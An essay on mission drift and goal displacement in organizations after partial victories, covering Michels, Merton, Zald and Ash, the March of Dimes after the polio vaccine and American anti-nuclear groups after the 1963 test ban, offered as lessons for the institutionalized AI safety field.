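# Mission drift and goal displacement after partial victory: what the history of organizations suggests for AI safety

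## What sociologists say happens to organizations that win

Organizations founded to solve a problem often continue after it is solved, or change after winning part of what they wanted. Some take up a new cause, some carry on as before with fewer followers, and some become little more than employers or social clubs under the old name. Sociologists have studied these outcomes since the early twentieth century, mostly in political parties, charities and reform movements, and disagree about how far organizations can avoid them.

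The AI safety field consists of the researchers, nonprofits, funders, company teams and government bodies that work to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. For most of its short history it had little money and almost no official standing, but it now has a good deal of both. Several governments have set up institutes to test AI models. The frontier labs, which build the most capable models and include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, employ safety researchers. They also publish safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which describe which model capabilities are dangerous and what the company will do when they appear. These are partial victories. A partial victory is a real gain, such as a law, a treaty or official recognition, that leaves a substantial part of the original problem unsolved. These gains also bring institutionalization,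 the process by which a movement acquires permanent staff, steady funding, official roles and routines. Nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe, so the field still has its original reason to exist, but it now also has salaries and positions to protect. Much of the sociology concerns organizations in this position.

### Michels and the iron law of oligarchy

The oldest theory came from Robert Michels (1876–1936), a German sociologist and disappointed member of the German Social Democratic Party. He attended its congresses in 1903, 1904 and 1905 and left the party in 1907. According to the encyclopedia entry *Michels, Robert*, he was disturbed by the gap between the party's revolutionary speeches and its cautious conduct, which became clear to him when a strike in the Ruhr failed in 1905. He published his explanation in 1911 as *Political Parties*.

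In *Oligarchy*, a set of English extracts from his book, Michels (1966) argues that workers need an organization because they are weak individually. But ten thousand members cannot meet regularly in one place, and could not settle their business by discussion if they did, so they appoint delegates. At first they control the delegates closely. The early Italian farm workers' leagues required a four-fifths majority to elect a chief, and he could not negotiate over wages until every member had signed a written authorization. Some English trade unions chose their delegates by lot.

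Then the work gets harder. Delegates need to know some law, speak well in public and keep accounts, and choosing them by lottery is a poor way to find people who can. The movement starts to train specialists. The German party opened a school in Berlin in 1906. Of its 141 students in 1910–11, 52 already held posts in the labor movement, 49 obtained one as soon as the course ended, and 40 went back to manual work. The specialists soon know more than the members can check. Members receive summary reports, committees debate in private, and control from below, in Michels's words, "becomes purely fictitious." Delegates who have held an office for some time come to have a customary right to it. Michels summarized the process as "Who says organization, says oligarchy."

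Michels's theory about who rules an organization can also explain why its aims change, because the new officials have something to lose. A man who has left the factory for a party office cannot easily go back, and a hostile government could take away the party's treasury, newspapers and seats in parliament. According to Vassilev (2018), in *Oligarchy, Iron Law of*, the leaders sought compromise with the imperial authorities to preserve the party, which a confrontation in the streets might have endangered, and the organization became an end in itself. Michels did not need to assume that the leaders were cynics. He mainly emphasized the demands of running a large organization, and he noticed that leaders often identified the party's interests with their own without being aware of it.

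One of the many criticisms of Michels's law is that it uses "oligarchy" too broadly. The entry *Michels, Robert* distinguishes ten things he called oligarchy, including the mere emergence of leaders, the growth of a paid staff, rigid ideology, and the shift from an ultimate goal to the survival of the organization. These need not occur together, since an organization can have professional leaders and keep its aim. Michels also relied on narrow evidence. Workers' parties are a weak basis for a law about organizations in general, because their leaders had unusually strong reasons to cling to office and their members had little schooling with which to challenge them. The political scientist Giovanni Sartori, whom Vassilev cites, granted Michels an iron law of bureaucracy but only a bronze law of oligarchy.

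A further difficulty, which affects every later argument about drift, is that Michels judged real parties against an ideal one, a group of believers who share the founders' understanding of the cause. By that standard, almost any broadening of appeal counts as decay, including the party's work on wages and in town councils, which met needs its members had at the time. Someone with a different standard could call the same change good sense. Michels also did not think resistance was pointless. He expected wider education to make members better able to check their leaders, and he compared the search for democracy to the fable of the sons who dig up a field for buried treasure, find none, and improve the soil.

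### Merton and the rule that becomes an end

In "Bureaucratic Structure and Personality" (1940), the American sociologist Robert K. Merton described how ordinary officials can produce a similar result. A large office works only if its staff behave predictably, so it trains them to follow rules strictly and rewards them for doing so with pensions, promotion by seniority and the good opinion of colleagues. To leave a margin of safety, the training has to instill more devotion to the rules than the work needs. In time, the officials grow attached to the rules themselves and lose sight of what they are for. When an unforeseen case arises, they apply the rules anyway, even though doing so defeats the rules' purpose. Merton called this the displacement of goals, in which "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value."

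His example was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian who piloted Richard Byrd's flight over the South Pole. Balchen had applied for American citizenship, which required five years' continuous residence. The Department of Labor ruled that he had interrupted his residence by going to Antarctica, although he had sailed under the American flag as a member of an American expedition. It is hard to see how that voyage counted against him on anything a residence requirement is meant to establish about an applicant.

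Merton's official gains nothing by the mistake, unlike Michels's leaders, who have livelihoods at stake. Merton's account therefore implies that goals can slip even in an organization full of honest and even selfless people. It also implies that they can slip before any victory. On this view, success matters mainly because it multiplies offices, procedures and careers, which create more opportunities for goals to slip.

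### Telling the changes apart

Writers on the subject use several terms, often loosely, for a change in an organization's aims, and the same case can look quite different depending on the term.

Goal displacement happens when people replace an organization's original aim with something that was meant to serve it, such as a rule, a budget or the organization's survival. For example, the directors of a charity for homeless people might rank projects by the donations they attract instead of the number of people they house, and close the one that houses the most people because donors find it dull.

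In goal succession, an organization openly adopts a new aim because it has achieved the old one or given it up. The standard example is the American foundation that turned from polio to birth defects. The sociologist David Sills had studied its volunteers in the 1950s.

Mission drift is a gradual shift of an organization's activity and resources away from its stated purpose, whether or not the statement changes. It can happen without anyone deciding on it. A legal-aid office might run one paid training course for local companies, then several, until its lawyers spend most of their hours on courses while the office still advertises free advice to tenants.

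In co-optation, an established institution absorbs a movement's leaders or demands and thereby changes what the movement asks for. Michels gives the example of the German party and trade-union leaders, who at first disliked the Young Socialist movement but took charge of it when they found they could not suppress it. The new committee for socialist youth had four members from the party executive, four from the unions and four from the Young Socialists, so the party and union members together could outvote the Young Socialists two to one.

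The categories overlap, and they call for different evidence. Drift shows up in budgets and staff lists. Displacement is a claim about what people are really pursuing, which an outsider has to infer, usually from what they do when the aim and the organization's interest conflict. Either can occur without the other. The legal-aid office may have drifted for a sound reason, if the courses pay for free advice that it could not otherwise afford. An organization can also be displaced without drifting, if it keeps doing what it always did long after the activity has stopped serving any purpose except to keep the staff employed. Co-optation is similarly hard to judge from someone's accepting a seat on a committee, since the seat may be the way to get part of a demand enacted. The judgment depends on whether the demand shrinks afterwards, and why.

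### The Townsend clubs and the temperance union

Two American studies from 1955 show how differently organizations can age.

Francis Townsend, a California doctor, proposed in the early 1930s that the federal government pay $200 a month to every citizen over sixty who gave up work and spent the money within the month. Economists estimated that the benefits would take half the nation's income, according to the Social Security Administration's *The Townsend Plan Movement*. The plan was still very popular. By 1936 the organization claimed more than three and a half million members and had collected over twenty million signatures, according to the encyclopedia entry *Townsend Plan*. Its organizer, Clements, drew people to meetings with card parties, quilting bees and raffles, and raised money from license plates, tire covers and badges.

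In 1935 Congress passed the Social Security Act, which gave old people a far smaller pension than Townsend had promised. His followers treated the act as an obstacle to their own plan. Their argument that the Townsend plan was better kept some appeal until 1950, when Congress sharply raised benefits. By then the movement had shrunk. In August 1935, 15,000 people had come to hear Townsend at an amusement park in Cleveland. The city had 80 active clubs in March 1938, but in 1947 it had 42 groups with at most 2,000 members in total, according to the Encyclopedia of Cleveland History.

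The sociologist Sheldon Messinger wanted to know what kept the remainder going. He observed that the organized part of a movement may remain intact long after the movement has lost its impetus, and that hardly anyone had studied how it adapts. In the Townsend case, he found that leaders and members had turned from winning the pension to maintaining the organization. Card parties, which had been a way to bring people in to hear about the plan, became the reason people came. The sale of goods, originally a way to pay for the campaign, helped sustain the clubs. Someone who compared lists of the clubs' activities from 1936 and 1950 might have noticed little change, so a program of events may not show whether an organization's goals have been displaced.

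The Woman's Christian Temperance Union took another path. *Social Structure and Moral Reform* (Gusfield, 1955) draws on the union's journals and reports and on interviews with its leaders. Before Prohibition, the union's central theme was humanitarian reform, and it presented abstinence as a remedy for the troubles of the poor. It was instrumental in winning the Eighteenth Amendment of 1919, which outlawed the liquor trade, and so achieved more of its aim than most reform movements do. The country repealed the amendment in 1933, and in the following years drinking became ordinary among the middle-class Americans who had given the union its standing.

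Gusfield found that the union held to total abstinence, turned its indignation on respectable moderate drinkers, and lost many of its better-off supporters. Theories of the time had suggested that it would instead adapt by softening its doctrine or finding a more popular cause. Half a century later, Rollins (2005) spent two years studying the organization through observation, interviews, surveys and focus groups. She found its members still campaigning against alcohol despite falling membership and insecure finances, which she called "persistence without performance."

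The Townsend clubs thus lost their aim but kept a core of members. The temperance union lost public support and was left with little influence even though it did not drift, which is a problem for the view that drift is the chief danger. Neither study shows how common its outcome is, since each follows a single organization that interested its author. They do show that the outcome Michels described is one of several possibilities.

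### Zald and Ash on success, becalming and failure

Mayer Zald and Roberta Ash gathered such cases into one theory in "Social Movement Organizations: Growth, Decay and Change" (1966). Garner and Zald (2012) recalled in *Now We Are Almost Fifty!* (Ash had by then become Garner) that the article grew out of a seminar with five students that Zald helped to teach in 1963. Much of the discussion concerned the limits of what they called the Weber-Michels model, after Michels and Max Weber, the German theorist of bureaucracy. Ash chose the final exam over a term paper because she considered herself lazy. Zald read her answer and thought that they could publish it.

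The model that Zald and Ash criticized treats three changes as one process. An organization's goals become more conservative, meaning closer to what the surrounding society already accepts; maintaining itself becomes its main activity; and power becomes concentrated among a few people. Zald and Ash treated these changes as separate processes and asked what conditions produce each one.

They argue that much of what happens to an organization depends on why people belong to it. They borrowed a distinction between purposive incentives (belief in the aim), solidary incentives (the company and standing that come with membership) and material incentives (money or goods). Movement organizations rely mainly on belief. This makes them easy to start but hard to keep going, because people who joined for the aim have less reason to stay once it is achieved or looks hopeless.

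Complete success is rare, and an organization that achieves it must either find new goals or cease to exist. Zald and Ash expected an organization to find new goals if it has its own base of members and money, independent of any parent body, and if solidary (social) or material incentives give people reasons to stay besides the old aim. A national network of local branches whose members have become friends and know how to raise money together meets both conditions, while a committee that several churches set up to pass one law meets neither.

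An organization can instead fail, either because it loses its legitimacy or because its supporters conclude that it will never achieve its goal. Those supporters may then turn to more radical means, care less about the goal, or direct their discontent at something else. The organization declines, but the movement around it may not.

Zald and Ash called the condition between the two "becalmed." A becalmed organization has built a base of support, influenced events and found a secure place for itself. Its goal is still relevant, but growth has slowed, and nobody expects to reach the goal soon. Partial victory often leads to this condition, which is probably the most instructive category for AI safety.

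Five of the article's numbered propositions deal with success and becalming. In plain words:

4. An organization that other organizations created is more likely to disappear after success than one with its own links to individual supporters. The parents can simply withdraw their staff and money.

5. An organization with a specific goal is more likely to disappear after success than one with a broad goal. It is plain when a bill has passed. It is never quite plain when peace or public health has arrived, and a broad goal always leaves a next task.

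6. An organization that tries to change individuals, and holds its members through fellowship, is less likely to disappear than one that tries to change society and relies on belief in the cause. There are always more individuals to change, and the fellowship has a value of its own.

7. An inclusive organization, which asks little of its members and lets them belong to rival groups, fades faster than an exclusive one, which demands heavy commitment. The exclusive organization is also more likely to take on new goals.

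8. A becalmed organization is the kind most likely to develop as Michels predicted. It has come to depend on material incentives, and its leaders control them, which allows both oligarchy and conservatism to grow.

The last of these explains when leaders will put maintaining the organization before pursuing its aim. Three conditions must hold together. The organization must be secure enough to be worth preserving. Its members must have stopped expecting victory soon, and so stopped pressing their leaders for it. And jobs and other material rewards that the leaders control must have replaced much of the motivation that shared belief used to provide. The prediction is weaker if any of these conditions is missing. Members who still expect to win will challenge complacent leaders, and leaders who could easily earn a living elsewhere have less to fear from a risky campaign.

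Even oligarchy need not make an organization timid. Zald and Ash pointed out that when leaders are more radical than their members, the members' apathy frees the leaders to become more radical still. Concentrated power is therefore weak evidence of drift unless one also knows what the leaders want. Zald and Ash concluded that neither growing conservatism nor self-preservation is an iron law, because both depend on conditions that one can specify and look for. McAdam, McCarthy and Zald, in *Social Movements* (1988), credited the article with undermining the then-dominant view that oligarchy was inevitable. Zald co-wrote both works, but later scholars have mostly read the article in the same way.

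The theory has weaknesses. Its propositions are hypotheses about what is more likely, which Zald and Ash drew from a modest number of case studies, and systematic comparison came only later. McAdam and colleagues noted that before 1970 sociologists outside this school wrote very little about what happens to a movement after it emerges. The cases were also mostly membership organizations, while much of the AI safety field has few or no members. It runs on grants, company budgets and public money, and many of its people could earn high salaries in the industry that worries them. Applying the propositions there means asking about funders and employees instead of members, and it is an open question how well the propositions would still hold.

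### Four questions for each case

The theory suggests four questions to ask of any organization that has won something.

1. How much of the aim did it win? The founding documents are the best guide here, because organizations tend to redescribe their original aim in the light of what they later got. A full success, a partial victory and a becalmed stalemate lead to different predictions.

2. What happened to its money and people? Income, staff and membership before and after the victory show whether supporters thought the work finished, and whether the organization had the independent base that Zald and Ash considered necessary for a second life.

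3. What did it do next, and did it say so? An announced change of aim is goal succession, and supporters can leave if they dislike it. The same change without an announcement is drift, and they may go on paying for work that has stopped.

4. Did the original problem persist or return? If it is gone, a new aim costs the old cause nothing. If it remains, or comes back as legal liquor did in 1933, someone has to be left who can still work on it.

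## The March of Dimes after the polio vaccine

The March of Dimes is an American charity for the health of mothers and babies. It began in 1938 as the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, with the single aim of conquering polio, a viral disease that can leave people permanently paralyzed. In 1955 a vaccine it had funded proved effective, and few charities have come so close to complete success. Its leaders then kept the organization going by choosing new diseases for it to fight, which is known as goal succession.

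### A charity built on small gifts

President Franklin Roosevelt, who was diagnosed with polio in 1921, founded the organization and put his friend and former law partner Basil O'Connor in charge. O'Connor led it for more than thirty years. According to the March of Dimes' own history, the comedian Eddie Cantor coined its later name, a play on the newsreel *The March of Time*, when he asked radio listeners to mail dimes to the White House. The first two days brought in $17.50. By the end of the appeal, people had sent 2,680,000 dimes.

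O'Connor built the foundation around small gifts. *Marching to a Different Mission* (Baghdady and Maddock, 2008), a case study from the foundation's archives, describes a national headquarters with 3,100 county chapters, which collected tens of millions of dollars from tens of millions of people. The money went to virus research, training for physical therapists and doctors, and patients' medical bills. Between 1938 and 1955 the foundation spent $233 million on patient care and gave significant help to more than 80 percent of American polio patients. By 1954 it was taking in nearly half of all donations to health charities, according to PBS, although tuberculosis, heart disease and cancer were greater threats to public health. Polio came in summer outbreaks and crippled children, and parents feared it out of proportion to the number of cases.

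### Planning before the victory

O'Connor saw the difficulty coming in 1951, when Jonas Salk, whom the foundation supported at the University of Pittsburgh, began developing a vaccine. That year O'Connor had lunch with Melvin Glasser, a child-welfare activist he had met while running the American Red Cross, and compared himself to the head of General Motors, whose automobile was about to be "declared obsolete." He asked Glasser to be "in charge of worrying" about the foundation's future, and Glasser joined the staff in 1953.

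Glasser began with opinion research. In early 1954 Gallup asked a representative national sample of 2,000 people what they knew about the foundation, how much they might support programs other than polio, and which other health problems they thought important. Gallup also asked chapter leaders and volunteers around the country why they worked for the foundation and what they thought it did well or badly. Columbia University's Bureau of Applied Social Research interviewed 234 chapter leaders and 1,000 members of the public to find out why they supported the foundation and how loyal they were to it.

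The results pleased the people who had commissioned the research. The foundation appeared to be the strongest voluntary health organization in the country and could probably expand into other fields if it kept its local chapters and middle-class volunteers. O'Connor concluded that closing such an organization would be "a criminal disservice to the American people."

He relied too heavily on the surveys. Interviewers asked about other programs when polio still frightened families every summer, and it is easy to say that one might give to something else without ever doing so. The chapter leaders were also among the people most attached to the foundation, so their loyalty was a poor guide to what an ordinary donor would do.

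Glasser used the results to write 28 criteria for judging a new program. One essential criterion was that the health problem should threaten people of every region and class, because the foundation relied on small gifts from a very large number of people. He then compiled national statistics on disease and disability, looking especially for problems that other national agencies neglected, and found 16 that needed urgent attention, including birth defects, juvenile delinquency and alcoholism. Several health agencies invited the foundation to take over their operations.

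The planning slowed for 18 months while Glasser helped direct the national trial of Salk's vaccine. On April 12, 1955, the foundation and the scientists announced that the vaccine was safe and effective. When reporters asked O'Connor what the foundation would do next, he said he was considering mental health, which he called the country's greatest single problem.

By November 1956, when O'Connor, Glasser and two colleagues met in the Bahamas to decide, the short list was old age, mental illness, arthritis and birth defects. Glasser had identified old age as a huge public health concern, but it did not meet many of his criteria. It did not follow naturally from the polio work or suit volunteers who thought of themselves as a citizen army against a disease. O'Connor thought that the public would regard it as welfare, that the chapters would take no interest, and that it offered no clear line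 of research. Thomas Rivers, the virologist who had designed the foundation's research program, feared that people would associate the foundation only with the old.

Mental illness was widespread but poorly defined, and little of the foundation's research applied to it. The planners expected shame and fear to discourage donors. They could not think what volunteers would do, since little was known about how to promote mental health. They also wondered whether the staff would find satisfaction in working with patients who took years to recover or never did.

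Arthritis and birth defects looked more promising. Both left children crippled and called for rehabilitation much like that for polio. Rivers also told the group that a virus might cause arthritis.

Many of these objections were about the foundation's needs, and someone who asked only which illness did the most harm might have chosen differently. But the planners could reasonably answer that an organization good at virus research and at collecting coins door to door should probably look for a problem where those skills are useful.

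### The broad mission and the loss of donors

In July 1958 O'Connor announced the new program at the Waldorf-Astoria in New York. The organization dropped "for Infantile Paralysis" from its name and became the National Foundation. It would continue its polio work and add arthritis, birth defects, other viral diseases and disorders of the central nervous system. O'Connor wanted a "flexible force" that could turn to new health problems as they arose. Volunteer leaders watched the announcement on closed-circuit television, and a chapter chairman in rural Utah told his local newspaper that he keenly looked forward to it, according to *Show Tells Of New Fields For The National Foundation Work*.

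Donors did not share his enthusiasm. Baghdady and Maddock blame the breadth of the mission, which set no limit on what the foundation might do next. People who gave dimes for polio had known what the money was for. The campaign now presented arthritis, birth defects and polio as "three faces of crippling," and each was hard to raise money for. People thought that polio was over and that arthritis was an inevitable part of growing old. They knew little about birth defects because families usually kept affected children at home or in institutions, and O'Connor said that the foundation was "aiming at a hidden target."

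The broad mission only partly explains the fall in donations. They had peaked at more than $64 million in 1954 and began to drop sharply as soon as the vaccine succeeded. By 1958 the foundation's revenue was $35 million, so much of the loss came before the new program began. O'Connor observed that income had fallen along with the number of polio cases. Many donors had already left, and the broad mission failed to win them back.

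The foundation also had little money to spare when the vaccine's success began to cut its income. Mawdsley (2016) describes serious financial strain by the summer of 1954. To finish the job it was founded for, the foundation had put $19 million into gamma globulin, a blood product that doctors hoped would prevent polio, and another $16.5 million into the vaccine trial and advance purchases of commercial vaccine.

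By 1959 the chapters in half the states were insolvent, and they owed hospitals about $7 million for the care of polio patients. O'Connor had promised to keep paying for that care under the new program, but he stopped in 1960. Headquarters also merged chapters to save money, and more volunteers left than it had expected. Some of them still thought of their chapter as part of "the Polio Foundation."

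### The patients whose aid ended

The vaccine could not help people whom polio had already paralyzed. Some needed a machine to breathe, and the foundation had helped create an alternative to hospital life for them. It set up regional respiratory centers and paid for a home care program at Rancho Los Amigos, a public hospital in Los Angeles County. *Independent Living—With Help* (Williamson, 2012) describes how the program maintained the equipment of hundreds of former patients and helped them with daily life. Mechanics and electricians were on call day and night. Even so, home care cost only a third to a half as much as hospital care, according to Polio Place, a website on the history of polio.

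The foundation began to withdraw from long-term polio care before the final cut. Under rules the National Foundation (1959) issued that May, chapters would "emphasize patient care in the early phases of disease." It explained that it had to use its resources where they could do the most good for everyone the expanded program covered. Children with arthritis or birth defects were now eligible too, so long-term polio patients had to share a shrinking fund with them.

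Laurie's *Polio Survivors Prove The Value of Home Care Services* reports that a study by the foundation had estimated that, without the centers' services, 40 percent of the patients then living at home would have spent the rest of their lives in custodial care. The centers lasted less than ten years, and when they closed, survivors had to find their own help. Some got money for attendants from welfare offices, churches or relatives, some hired students or retired neighbors, and some moved to another state. But in Los Angeles the home care program continued until 1978, by which time private companies had begun to offer the same services.

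Many polio survivors developed post-polio syndrome, a new weakness that appears decades after the infection, so the disease still affected them after the foundation had ended the epidemics. Gavi's *For Some Survivors, Polio Casts a Long Shadow* quotes one survivor as saying that research stopped once the disease had "supposedly disappeared." *Hundreds of thousands of Americans live with the long-term effects of polio*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota, reports that few clinicians have experience in treating the syndrome.

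It is not clear that polio patients would have done better if the foundation had closed in 1955, since it would have stopped paying hospital bills. They might have done better if it had stayed a polio charity for another decade and spent its declining income on care for existing patients. Glasser's short list included four new causes but not that option.

### Recovery with a single cause

O'Connor paid off the hospital debt over several years by moving money from chapters with a surplus to those in deficit. From 1960, he also required every chapter to send a quarter of its net campaign income to a central research fund. The chapters accepted this and took the lead in raising money for the Salk Institute, a research laboratory in California.

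The foundation knew little about its new diseases, so it hired people who knew more. William Clark, a rheumatologist, proposed a national network of treatment centers at teaching hospitals, where doctors from several specialties would treat each patient together. By late 1964 the foundation supported 51 centers for birth defects and 27 for arthritis. Hundreds of chapters pooled what money they had to help, because the chapters no longer paid polio patients' bills and the centers gave them something to show their neighbors. Virginia Apgar, the anesthesiologist who devised the standard score for the health of newborns, traveled the country explaining birth defects to volunteers and the public. Her talks helped relieve the guilt many parents felt.

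Arthritis remained a source of conflict because the field already had a charity, the Arthritis and Rheumatism Foundation. It had proposed a merger before the expansion, but its chapters voted the merger down and asked O'Connor to wait a year before entering their field. He refused, arguing that diseases "are not the personal property of individual organizations." Some of the rival's representatives then complained to the press that the National Foundation would not cooperate with anyone. In 1963 the rheumatologists' professional association, worried about public confusion and duplicated expense, brought the two sides together. The following year O'Connor agreed to give up his arthritis program to a strengthened charity, the Arthritis Foundation, and Clark left to become its president.

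By then vaccination had brought polio firmly under control, and birth defects were the foundation's only remaining major cause. It expanded its public education about them and held its first conference to train volunteer leaders. In 1965 donations rose for the first time in ten years.

Baghdady and Maddock credit the single focus. Their explanation is plausible, since volunteers could again say in one sentence what the money was for. But the foundation had also cleared its debts, opened dozens of centers and given Apgar several years to make birth defects familiar. Donors who cared only about polio had presumably already left, so fewer were left to lose. One organization's accounts are not enough to separate these causes.

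The recovery was also smaller after adjusting for inflation. Donations did not pass $64 million again until the 1980s, and prices had risen about fourfold by then. The $244 million in revenue that Baghdady and Maddock report for about 2007 was worth roughly half of what the public gave in 1954. The March of Dimes survived as a large charity but never regained its former place in American life.

### Why Sills expected it to adapt

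David Sills predicted the foundation's survival in *The Volunteers* (1957), which grew out of the Columbia bureau's study. He finished the book before O'Connor announced the new program. He thought the foundation would adjust well to losing its main goal because its volunteers had already changed its character. *Voluntary Associations*, by Banton and Sills, repeats his conclusion that the volunteers had made it "something other than a special purpose association."

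Sills's argument depended on what the volunteers thought they belonged to. *Participation and Movement Orientation* (Sklair, 1965) summarizes the evidence. Volunteers in the permanent chapters got satisfaction from serving patients, while those in the yearly March of Dimes campaign enjoyed carrying out a large task well. Of the volunteers Sills called joiners, 71 percent regarded the foundation as a social movement. Someone who enjoys organizing a door-to-door collection can do it for another disease. The foundation also had its own members and income, which Zald and Ash later said an organization needs to take up new goals.

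Sills compared the March of Dimes with four other organizations. The Townsend clubs and the temperance union had failed to adapt when their circumstances changed. The YMCA had adapted successfully by giving less attention to evangelism and more to sports and social life, and by admitting women and non-Protestants. The Red Cross had added a blood donor program when its wartime work ended. Sills warned that this evidence was too fragmentary to establish when organizations adapt.

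A decade later Sills judged that events had proved him right, since the foundation was by then a successful charity for birth defects. He was right that it would survive, but the record fits his explanation, the volunteers' flexible loyalty, less well. Many of those volunteers left when patient aid ended, and the 3,100 chapters of 1958 had become 52 by about 2007. O'Connor's determination and a headquarters that could move money between chapters probably mattered at least as much as the volunteers' view of the foundation. Sklair made a related criticism, that Sills had collected the right material but never directly connected the volunteers' attitudes to change in the organization.

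### Good use of an organization, or survival in search of a purpose?

Critics have used the case as a warning. Patti's *What Will You Do If You Win?* quotes the economist Alex Tabarrok on the "March of Dimes problem." He says that the foundation "never planned for" success, and that it then took on so many other tasks that nobody can easily judge whether it does a good job. The first claim is wrong, because O'Connor had started planning four years before the vaccine was proved. The second fits the years after 1958 well but the later organization less well, because outsiders can evaluate its figures on premature birth. The foundation's campaign against premature birth originally aimed to cut the national rate from 11.9 to 10.1 percent of births. A local program that it ran with partners in Kentucky from 2007 aimed for a 15 percent reduction in its target areas, and the reduction in its trial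 period was 6.5 percent.

Joe Maciariello goes further in the Drucker Institute's *When the Mission Has Been Met*. He thinks managers should disband an organization when it has fulfilled its mission, and resist the temptation to go on doing good in fields where others are stronger. He points out that the March of Dimes now attracts a tiny share of donations and has high administrative costs. In his judgment, institutions such as Children's Hospital of Los Angeles pursue similar aims more effectively, so donors' money might do more there.

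The planning record gives this criticism some support. O'Connor and his colleagues looked for a disease to suit the existing organization, and they ruled out old age partly because it would not interest the chapters. Those choices are consistent with treating survival as an end in itself, and the sociologist James Henslin uses the case in a textbook as a classic example of goal displacement.

But the foundation's leaders would have behaved in much the same way if they simply believed that the organization was useful. Its network for raising tens of millions of dollars in small gifts and directing them to research had taken years to build, and others could not have rebuilt it quickly. The network went on to produce results. The foundation paid for work on a vaccine against rubella, which causes birth defects when pregnant women catch it, and in 1976 it called for the regional networks of intensive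 care units that now treat premature babies. The arthritis settlement is also evidence against the harsher reading, because leaders who cared only about survival probably would not have handed a rival both a program and the doctor who ran it, though the foundation did gain a clearer appeal by doing so.

On balance, the change of aim looks defensible, in good part because O'Connor made it openly. Donors heard about the new mission at a press conference, and those who disliked it could stop giving, as a great many did. The treatment of the polio patients is harder to defend. They depended on a promise that O'Connor had renewed when he expanded the program, and unlike the donors, they could not simply leave.

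### The organization in 2025 and 2026

The foundation took the March of Dimes name in the late 1970s and shortened it to its present form in 2007. It has concentrated on premature birth since the early 2000s. No single discovery is likely to end premature birth as the vaccine ended polio epidemics, so its present leaders are unlikely to face O'Connor's choice. Its work in 2025 and 2026 covers research, education for pregnant women, community programs, lobbying and support for families with babies in intensive care, and it grades every state on premature births in a yearly report card. It is based in Arlington, Virginia, and its president is Cindy Rahman. Charity Navigator, which rates American nonprofits, gave it three stars out of four in 2024. It had received two in most years between 2003 and 2022, though those earlier ratings mainly measured finances and accountability.

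## American anti-nuclear groups after the 1963 test ban and the 1980s freeze campaign

The March of Dimes lost donors because polio was disappearing, but American campaigners against nuclear weapons twice lost most of their followers while the weapons remained. The first decline came after the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The second came in the mid-1980s, a few years after supporters of a freeze on both superpowers' arsenals filled Central Park. Both declines followed partial victories, and unlike the polio case, they leave open whether the organizations abandoned the problem or the public stopped supporting them.

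### Fallout and the test ban

Fallout, the radioactive dust that test explosions threw into the air, was a danger scientists could measure in the 1950s, while most Americans could only imagine a nuclear war. *From Activism to Apathy*, by the historian Paul Boyer (1984), describes how fear of fallout grew. American tests in 1954 spread radioactive ash over seven thousand square miles of the Pacific and brought illness and death to Japanese fishermen 85 miles from the test site. Radioactive rain fell on Chicago in 1955. By 1959 strontium-90, which the body stores in bones and teeth as if it were calcium, was turning up in wheat and milk. According to the historian Lawrence Wittner in Foreign Policy In Focus, the chemist Linus Pauling had predicted in 1957 that the tests already carried out would cause a million early deaths.

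The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) announced itself in November 1957 with a newspaper advertisement by Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who became its co-chair. In it, SANE called on all countries to suspend nuclear testing at once. According to Wittner's *Looking Back*, SANE said a halt would stop the contamination from tests and provide "a place to begin on the larger question of armaments control." SANE's founders therefore wanted a test ban partly as a means to disarmament.

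Other groups joined the campaign. Students in Chicago formed the Student Peace Union in 1959, and its national conventions soon drew hundreds of delegates. On November 1, 1961, women in 60 cities held a one-day strike under the name Women Strike for Peace. Organizers said 50,000 women took part, but *The Power of Women Strike for Peace* (Robinson, 2021) reports that the movement's historian could not verify the number. Many of the strikers belonged to SANE and found its male leaders slow to act. They campaigned with the slogan "Pure Milk Not Poison" and told mothers how to use powdered milk instead of fresh.

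Public opposition helped bring about a pause in nuclear testing from October 1958, which the Soviet Union broke in August 1961. Cousins then carried messages between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. In April 1963 he spent six hours persuading Khrushchev that a quarrel over inspections was an honest misunderstanding. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed on the Partial Test Ban Treaty that July, and the Senate approved it in September by 80 votes to 19.

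The treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space. It left underground tests legal and, unlike the 1997 landmine treaty, did not restrict the weapons themselves. SANE's first advertisement had raised concerns about both contamination and armaments, and the treaty dealt with most of the contamination but made only a start on armaments.

Both superpowers moved their tests underground. The United States conducted more tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before, and some of the explosions were fifty times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. American engineers also learned to put up to sixteen separately aimed warheads on one missile. The arms-control specialist Bernard Feld, whom Boyer quotes, called the treaty an "ecological blessing" but "an arms-control disaster." The world's stock of nuclear weapons kept growing and eventually reached about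 70,000, according to Wittner in Foreign Policy In Focus.

### Why the public lost interest

In 1959, 64 percent of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem. By 1965 only 16 percent did, and the subject soon disappeared from the list of urgent problems. Magazines also published far fewer articles on nuclear weapons. The two polls are six years apart, so they cannot show that the 1963 test ban treaty caused the change, but the Student Peace Union disbanded within months of the treaty, after only 25 delegates came to its spring 1964 convention. In January 1964, Eugene Rabinowitch, editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, had already written that the "acute concern and frantic search for solutions did not last long."

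Boyer thinks people were mostly wrong to relax, given what was happening to the arsenals. One popular explanation for their loss of interest, from the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, is that people numb themselves to a threat they cannot bear to think about. Another is the influence of the Pentagon and its contractors. Boyer accepts that both had some effect, but they were present throughout the nuclear age, so they cannot explain why Americans marched in 1962 and lost interest in 1964. He offers five explanations specific to the period.

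The first reason is that the risk seemed smaller. Governments signed one treaty after another, and each looked like progress even when its terms did little to stop the arms race. Boyer allows that the relief was partly justified. People's fear depends on how likely war seems as well as on the number of weapons, and relations with Moscow did improve after the Cuban missile crisis.

People also had fewer reminders of nuclear weapons. Underground tests produced no clouds to film and no fallout warnings, the government played down civil defense, and novelists and film-makers turned to other subjects.

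Nuclear power improved the public image of atomic energy. The United States had 37 nuclear plants by 1973. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, gave a speech in 1967 called "Need We Fear Our Nuclear Future?" and answered no without mentioning weapons.

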